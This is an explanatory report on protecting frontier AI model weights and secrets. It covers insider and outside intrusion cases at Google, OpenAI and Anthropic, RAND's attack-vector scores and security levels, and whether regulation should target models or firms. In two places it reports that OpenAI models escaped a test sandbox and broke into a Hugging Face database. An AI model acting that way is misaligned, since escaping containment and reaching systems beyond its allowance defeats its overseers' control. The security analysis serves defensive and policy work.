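# Model weight security and insider risk as duties of the whole AI company

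## What does a model approval regulate, and what does a firm license regulate?

A frontier AI model, one that matches or exceeds the best capabilities of its day, is stored as a very large file of numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months and large sums producing that file, keep it on servers they own or rent, and sell access to the model over the internet. A government can regulate the model or the company that makes it. The choice matters particularly for security, because the locks, logins and staff checks that protect one model's file usually protect the company's other models too.

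### What a thief gets

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, also called parameters. A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, and the weights determine that output, as NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report on models with published weights. To train a model, the developer runs it on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. The weights fit into a structure called the architecture, which takes far less space to write down.

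*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because they combine the results of everything expensive in training, including computing, data and improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Someone who already held the weights could therefore have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4. A thief also needs the architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights file.

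NTIA noted that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot rescind access or moderate how others use them. The same is true of stolen weights. Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can still pass it on. NTIA added that very large models tend to run in commercial data centers, which can be sent takedown requests. That may help against a careless startup, but probably not against a foreign state with its own data centers. By 2024, RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and on a model whose leak the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

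The developer's safeguards do not bind the thief either. Some work through the company's servers, such as filters on questions and answers, logs, and the power to close an account, so they do not affect a copy running on the thief's machines. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. NTIA notes that adversaries can remove these by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new data that takes much less skill, money and computing than training a model from scratch. People also talk models into forbidden answers through the company's own service, but there the company can see the attempt and close the gap, which it cannot do with a stolen copy.

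### From checkpoint to retirement

RAND considered five environments in which a model needs protection, and copies of the weights can exist in each of them.

Model weights can be stolen before training ends. During a run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, because runs routinely fail partway and have to restart from an earlier copy, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention in passing in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Copies of a half-trained model, and later of a nearly finished one, therefore sit on the training cluster's storage before there is any product to approve. A late checkpoint is probably worth almost as much to a thief as the final weights.

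Researchers then fine-tune the trained model, and each variant they save is another set of weights. Some variants are more dangerous than anything the public will see. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that evaluators often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the released product's guardrails. The article was published after OpenAI admitted that a guardrail-free version of its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database. Employees also use models within the company before customers get them, for instance to write code. This internal deployment requires copies of the weights on whatever machines run the work.

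Release usually means an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends and receives text. The customer has no access to the weights, but the developer has to keep the model online at all hours, and RAND observes that this limits how far the company can isolate it. In an on-premises deployment, a separate organization runs the model on its own systems, so a copy leaves the developer's systems and the safety of the weights depends partly on that organization's staff.

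Retiring a model ends the service but does not by itself delete the files. A retired model can be stolen as easily as when it was on sale unless the company deletes the final weights and every checkpoint, variant and backup, and its on-premises customers delete their copies. It may also have fewer people looking after it.

RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways attackers bypass a security system entirely, and it urges developers to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale takes effect after several of these copies have been made.

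### Approving a model and licensing a firm

Under per-model approval, a developer must get an authority's permission or satisfy a rule before it trains, releases or transfers each model. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The legislative tracker CongressDocket summarizes the bill as covering systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying without complying.

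An approval condition is something a developer must do to obtain or keep permission for a particular model. In the Senate bill, one such condition is taking part in the testing program. A security condition could be narrow ("encrypt this model's weights wherever they are stored") or broad ("screen every employee who could reach them"). Both refer to a single model, but the broad one also regulates how the company manages its employees.

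Governments can also stop a model that is already in use. On June 12, 2026, US export control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two models. Washington lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. CNA's October 2026 report *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the two as the company's most advanced models. The restrictions took no license away from Anthropic, since Congress had passed no law requiring one. The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October would also act on the model. At the Commerce Department's request, a federal judge could order a model suspended if it posed an imminent and very grave risk.

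A firm license permits a company to carry on an activity, such as banking, and imposes continuing duties that cover all its work in that activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast American financial and insurance regulation, which works largely through the firm and often scales with its size, with drug regulation, where requirements apply first to each product. They favor regulating frontier AI through the firm, and offer sample statutory wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research and development.

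A rule can address the whole company without being a license. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, nobody needs permission to begin. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would set audit duties by a company's revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The only licenses it mentions in the bill are for the independent organizations that would assess the developers.

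In their plain forms, the three instruments compare like this:

| | Per-model approval | Approval condition | Firm license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that meets a definition, such as a training-compute threshold | The developer's need for permission for that model | A company's wish to carry on the activity |
| Thing examined | The model: capabilities, test results, sometimes code and weights | Whatever the condition names, which may include networks and staff | The company: management, security, staff, procedures |
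| Moment of decision | Before training, release or transfer | With the approval, and later if the rule provides for checks | Before the activity starts, then at inspection or renewal |
| How long the duty lasts | Until the decision, or while the model stays in use | As long as the developer needs that permission | As long as the company holds the license |
| Sanction | Refusal or suspension of the model, fines | Loss of permission for that model | Restriction or loss of the right to operate, fines |

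A law can require both a firm license and model approvals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require government authorization for companies that develop or distribute qualifying models and a separate approval for each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company could lose its authorization to operate. Labs would also have to open their entire digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, to the head of a new federal department, as Wilkins (2026) reported in November in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. An inspector with that access would see the company's defenses as a whole, whichever model prompted the visit.

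The decision can also be made earlier. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. The first check would then come before most of the copies described above are made. He added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

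### The people and systems behind the file

An insider is a person with authorized access who steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. Insiders can be employees, contractors or partners, and they include spies who get themselves hired and staff whom an authoritarian home government pressures into spying, as Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) noted. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in one of the company's executive conference rooms. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer replied that the allegations were "wholly out of character" and that he was charged under a federal recording statute, not with trade-secret theft or acting as a foreign agent. If the charge is true, his ordinary access to the building as an employee made the act possible.

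An insider threat program is the vetting, training, monitoring and investigation an organization uses to try to prevent and detect harm by insiders. As part of such training, OpenAI has presented its staff with a scenario in which a stranger at a San Francisco playground keeps turning up with a child, makes small talk, asks about work, and is actually a spy. According to Mint, employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

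Access control is the set of rules and technology that determine which people and programs may reach which systems and files. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, from November 2026, gives an example of missing access control. Five people familiar with the matter said that anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many company projects. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and nation-states. Good access control for weights is at least feasible, because most people who use a model never need to read the weight file. RAND recommends software interfaces that let them run the model without being able to copy it.

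An enclave is a separate part of a company's systems that holds its most sensitive assets under stricter controls. For example, a company could store the weights on a group of machines cut off from the office network, with hardware that limits how fast any data can leave. RAND includes both the isolation and the speed limit in its scale of five security levels. The limit works because the weights are such a large file. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take about eleven and a half days to copy out, which gives somebody time to notice.

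A company can build an enclave around one model, but its other security arrangements are harder to divide by model. A background check covers a person, who may work on three models this year and a fourth next year, and the same login system may give her access to all of them. She also takes what she has learned with her. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems generally, cannot be isolated in a single file as weights can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and human memory, and that some can leak in a brief conversation.

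A company's security arrangements serve all its models, which complicates even modest proposals for regulating models one at a time. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each frontier model before deployment, with no license and no mandatory standards. Each entry would include a description of the security protecting the model's key components. A developer with four registered models would presumably describe much the same guards, logins and vetting four times. If adequate security became a condition of registration, a regulator could refuse the fourth model because the vetting was poor. The same vetting would also protect the three models already on sale and the checkpoints of a fifth. A decision about the fourth model alone leaves open what happens to the others.

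## How do model weights and secrets get out of an AI company?

Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI model theft comes from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six national security officials specializing in information security, and two experts on insider threats. It identified 38 "attack vectors", meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. RAND included an attack if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if the technique was new but most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear.

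### Thirty-eight attacks, five classes of attacker

RAND divided attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). The classes differ in people, time, money and the access an attacker starts with.

| Class | Examples | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
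| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have far fewer resources but begin with access | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

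RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND then estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed for each pair of attack and attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives one attack from each category and the number of attacks RAND listed in that category.

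| Category (number of attacks) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering, such as tricking staff out of a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Using a flaw in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
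| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Using existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Going through services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
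| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In a supply chain attack, the attacker gets in through software or hardware that the company buys from somebody else. RAND gives an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of success, an individual professional 20 to 40 percent, a crime syndicate 60 to 80 percent, and both classes of state attacker more than 80 percent. More capable attackers probably do better because finding a flaw in another firm's product takes a lot of labor. RAND warns that each score describes one operation, and a well-known company attracts many. If five individual professionals each had a 30 percent chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

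The scores for bribery, an insider route, follow a different pattern. Amateurs and individual professionals both get 20 percent or less, presumably because a $10,000 bribe would tempt few well-paid engineers. The score jumps to 60 to 80 percent for OC3, stays there for ordinary state operations and passes 80 percent only for top-priority ones. One reason for the jump may be that RAND placed insiders in OC3 and scored each class by the member best at each attack. It grouped insiders with crime syndicates because robust defense against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. As a result, readers can't tell from an OC3 score how dangerous a disgruntled researcher acting alone would be.

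Someone who accepts a bribe can hand over anything the company has given them access to. If one login opens the storage for four models, a single bribe can get the briber all four.

A state can also get its own spy hired, which RAND calls candidate placement. RAND estimates that this attack has at most a 20 percent chance of success for OC1 through OC3, 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and over 80 percent for OC5.

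RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these percentages are not the chance of losing the weights. If a theft took three independent steps with a 70 percent chance each, it would succeed about 34 percent of the time. RAND also assumed the target was an average tech company with only the security measures that are available everywhere, so attacks should succeed less often against a better-defended company.

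The scores are also less precise than they look in a grid. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts differed widely on spying, break-ins and supply chains, and much less on ordinary hacking. They largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights keeps the same five classes of attacker and lists 44 attack vectors against those insights.

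### Engineers with a badge

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to the indictment described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. His job already gave him access to them. Prosecutors said he pasted material into Apple's Notes app and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, as ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported. From June 2022 a Chinese technology company was secretly paying him $14,800 a month, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*. While he worked in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance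 to make it look as if he was at the office.

Google noticed in December 2023, when Ding uploaded another batch of files to a personal account while in China. This was more than eighteen months after the first upload listed in the indictment and about seven months after the last. Ding told an internal investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he soon resigned. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, according to a November Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express.

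The stolen files described the design of Google's AI supercomputers and included software for coordinating them. The reported charges did not mention weights. BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024) reports that when prosecutors announced the case, they did not allege that Ding had given specific Google data to either of his Chinese companies. Google used that infrastructure for its large models generally, so the loss cannot be tied to any one of them. Ding was not on a particular model's team either, so a rule about who may access a given model's weights could easily have failed to cover him.

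In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over an alleged attempt to record confidential meetings. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the evidence at trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI's security team found a thumb-size recorder on September 30, folded in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The recorder was a small circuit board with a microphone, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera at the time, but OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television on October 5. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended,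 according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

The allegations have grown since the arrest. At first no recordings were publicly known, because OpenAI had recovered no files from the device's memory card. On November 23 prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer. Dozens were of OpenAI meetings or conversations in September, many involving "what may be trade secrets", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He had apparently uploaded some to Dropbox, a file-sharing service, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential partnership document. Prosecutors put the total at over 160 hours, including at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena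 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relayed the Financial Times. Investigators believe the device was installed in the television around September 28. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, the bugging went on for weeks before a routine check uncovered it.

The October 27 indictment contained only the recording charge, not trade-secret theft or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyers deny that he was spying for the government or has covert ties to it, and Antena 3 reports that they describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*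 (2026), they also said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete. On November 24, a magistrate judge who had earlier ordered him held allowed his release on a $1 million bond with electronic monitoring and a curfew (Infobae, *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero*, 2026). The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, 2026).

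OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone is poorly suited to stealing weights, but it can pick up research plans and partnerships, and a single executive meeting may cover several models. Prosecutors also say he repeatedly questioned Codex, OpenAI's own AI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials, and asked for related internal context such as Slack messages. An assistant that can search a whole company's documents and chats lets an employee with bad intentions search them too. Checking rooms for hidden devices and deciding what such an assistant may retrieve are jobs for the whole company, since it is hard to imagine doing either for just one model.

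### Outsiders who reached the office systems

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. Reuters does not say how OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only company-wide channels in Slack, the workplace chat service. That limits the damage, since multi-terabyte weight files are not kept in chat channels. But staff had discussed GPT-4 where every colleague could read it, so the hacker could read it too.

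The two intrusions from 2026 are better documented because the intruders reported themselves. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached internal systems, including the shared repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), they started by posting a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum, and the intrusion took less than 72 hours and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. It says the repository does not contain model weights.

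That attack took few resources by RAND's standards. Three people working for three days spent less time than RAND allows an OC2 attacker, a lone professional with a $10,000 budget, and Hacktron's AI bill was under a third of that budget. The researchers were security specialists, so a typical OC2 attacker might not have managed it. But RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work of a break-in, and $10,000 presumably buys more hacking now. RAND did mark some attacks as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all AI-specific attacks.

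It did not mark attacks through a supplier's products that way, and that is how Cathedral got into Anthropic. Cathedral is a months-old security startup founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and it was working under a program in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers spent several days trying to break in directly and failed. They then set AI agents on the business software that Anthropic buys from other firms. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and The Washington Post made them public on October 26.

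Anthropic confirmed the access but described it more narrowly. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said nobody had reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic took the affected services offline until the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and found no sign that anyone else had used those flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

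Cathedral and Anthropic both have a financial interest in how the report is received. Cathedral offers cybersecurity services to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The most useful opinion may be that of Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better, though he also called third-party software a huge problem for any company.

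Infobae's account of the Anthropic break-in argues that each AI lab is really two companies. One builds the model under tight security, and the other handles payroll and Slack with the same tools as any ordinary business. According to Infobae, the intruders all came in through the second. If this is right, it supports a narrow security duty, because the protections around the weights seem to have held. But there is little evidence that those protections are strong, since these incidents may never have tested them. Hacktron and Cathedral were looking for flaws to report, and there is no public sign that either tried to get the weights. The employee accused of bugging OpenAI had a microphone, which could not have copied them.

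Slack messages and meeting transcripts can contain algorithmic insights that help a rival build its own model. A more serious attacker can also use them to learn who has access to the weights and whom to bribe or deceive.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

After OpenAI disclosed the recording device, some former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters for its November investigation that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared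 the memo with some board members after the Slack intrusion.

The most far-reaching complaint was about open access to OpenAI's shared code repository. Its size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material, and in July Hacktron showed that outsiders could get to it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service, though the company and one of the sources say it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models. OpenAI's own agents escaped one of those sandboxes in July.

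OpenAI disputes the overall picture. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called the company one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said its recent actions showed its security program "doing its job". The company said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models. By saying that it "now" conducts regular reviews of internal tools, OpenAI comes close to conceding the three sources' point about the past.

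Reuters's sources are anonymous, and people who lost an argument inside a company may remember it as more one-sided than it was. But the two accounts of the shared repository differ mostly over how sensitive its contents are. Will DePue, a former researcher, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some of OpenAI's later actions also suggest that the critics had a point. One of the sources said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint".

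All of these complaints are about the company as a whole. When engineers leave product work to fix the repository or the sandboxes, they improve security for every model that uses them and delay the company's whole schedule. If management was trading security for speed, as the critics believed, it was doing so throughout the company. A condition on the next model would give the company a reason to change that for one launch, but the change might not last.

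### The thefts nobody has reported

None of these five cases is a confirmed theft of weights, and no public account seems to establish that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems. The nearest precedents are still the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counted in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts might mean that weights are well protected, or that the people able to steal them do not get caught.

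RAND gives reasons to take the second possibility seriously. Most groups that break into a network and stay there, typically working for states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected operations systematically underestimates how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are.

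These cases surfaced in ways that fit that warning. Google noticed a suspicious upload long after the main copying had ended. A routine check turned up a recorder in a television. Hacktron and Cathedral told the companies, which a foreign intelligence service would not do. The known cases therefore skew toward careless insiders and honest outsiders, and they contain almost nothing about the OC4 and OC5 operations that worry RAND most. Five incidents at three companies are also too few to estimate a rate of theft.

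The assurances that the weights were untouched come from the companies themselves. In the recording case, OpenAI said only that it had "no indications" of weight theft "at this time". That was in October, before prosecutors reported finding the audio files.

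## What do the proposed security levels require, and which controls belong to one model?

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to stop one of the study's five classes of attacker. For each level, RAND wrote a benchmark listing the measures it estimated, after consulting its experts, to be the minimum needed to reach it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2.

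RAND defined each security level as a property of "a system", but from SL2 upward, the first item on every list requires the organization to have already put the lower levels' controls in place. RAND also expected that companies might one day choose security measures based on each model's assessed risk. A law requiring "SL3 for this model" would therefore apply a standard written for systems to a single model, and the company would have to do most of the work.

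### The five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Logins with a second factor, encrypted weights, a log of access to them, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside security reviews, checks on suppliers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage, hardened interfaces, an insider threat program, constant penetration testing, two independent layers of security |
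| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

A company can reach SL1 largely by buying standard products. Its IT team installs updates within two weeks, its screens lock after about a minute idle, and its security team may be one person. RAND advises companies at this stage against building their own security tools because these would be more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

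SL2 mostly requires ordinary good security practice, applied everywhere. For the weights specifically, it requires the company to keep them on servers, not laptops, and either to prevent unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet SL2 and still have no plan for an insider like Google engineer Linwei Ding.

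At SL3 the company must assume that an attacker already has unauthorized access or has studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who still can must work through software that makes copying difficult. SL3 is the first level to include an insider threat program. RAND also recommends securing the full supply chain, including the air conditioners. It calls for routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, but lists them under weight security, so they presumably apply where the weights are kept and might not have found the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room.

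From SL4 upward, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One measure is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. RAND thought in mid-2024 that this was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. SL4 also has non-technical measures, such as vetting investors, occasionally testing employees' integrity and putting leak prevention ahead of the company's other goals.

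RAND described systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop the attackers they are meant to withstand, but said only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. At SL5, the weights would sit on a network cut off from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND left the question of how to secure those copies to further research.

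RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details of SL3 and, more deeply, over what the two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, should contain. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They argued as heatedly over hardware limits on output, which some considered an excellent defense and others a useless obstacle to legitimate work. Most of these experts would therefore support the details of a regulation based on SL2, but not of one based on SL4.

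### From benchmarks to checklists

RAND wrote in 2024 that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It meant them to inform security teams' decisions, and said the levels alone did not imply how much security anyone had to provide. Some of the measures, such as a "reasonably up-to-date" login infrastructure, would also be hard to audit. Several groups have since rewritten parts of the scale so that auditors could use them.

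The proposed security levels start from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, and already widely used by high-security organizations. To adapt the catalog to a special purpose, a group writes an overlay. According to NIST, an overlay selects controls, modifies them for particular risks, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalog leaves open. For example, the catalog's control on personnel screening lets each organization decide how often to rescreen its staff. An overlay can set the interval to "every 13 months", and an auditor can then check the dates.

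RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 25, 2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalog. The controls are meant to protect against organized criminals and insiders, and against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, presumably most of the 38 from its earlier study. RAND designed them so that a company can add them step by step within six to twelve months.

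RAND's 2024 tables list 106 measures from SL1 through SL3. The new framework lists about two and a half times as many, but the work doesn't grow by that much because its catalog divides the work into smaller pieces. One old entry, "insider threat program", could correspond to several controls on screening, monitoring and training. The six to twelve months are RAND's estimate, and the actual time will depend on what a company already has in place. Developers often release models at shorter intervals than that, so a company that began the work for one model might finish it in time for the model after next.

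In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest security level. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together AI companies, data center operators and government security specialists. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force concedes that the industry's current best practices fall short of SL5, and it thinks that on the present path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

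The draft contains 43 controls in ten of the catalog's families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It has fewer controls than RAND's SL3 framework because Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programs. They leave most of the other controls required for SL5 to later versions.

Thiergart and colleagues' design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave must fit in one building. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, and staff must use encrypted physical media to move anything too large to send under the cap. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

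The rooms must follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have no wireless devices and normally no windows, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The racks that hold the weights must weaken stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside can read the signals. Chipmakers must include the required security features before finalizing a chip's design. A company would therefore have to order chips and plan buildings before knowing which models they would hold.

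Thiergart and colleagues also assign every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels. All five require a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Staff at the third level report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs. Those at the fifth, who have custody of the weights, also accept restrictions after they leave. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.

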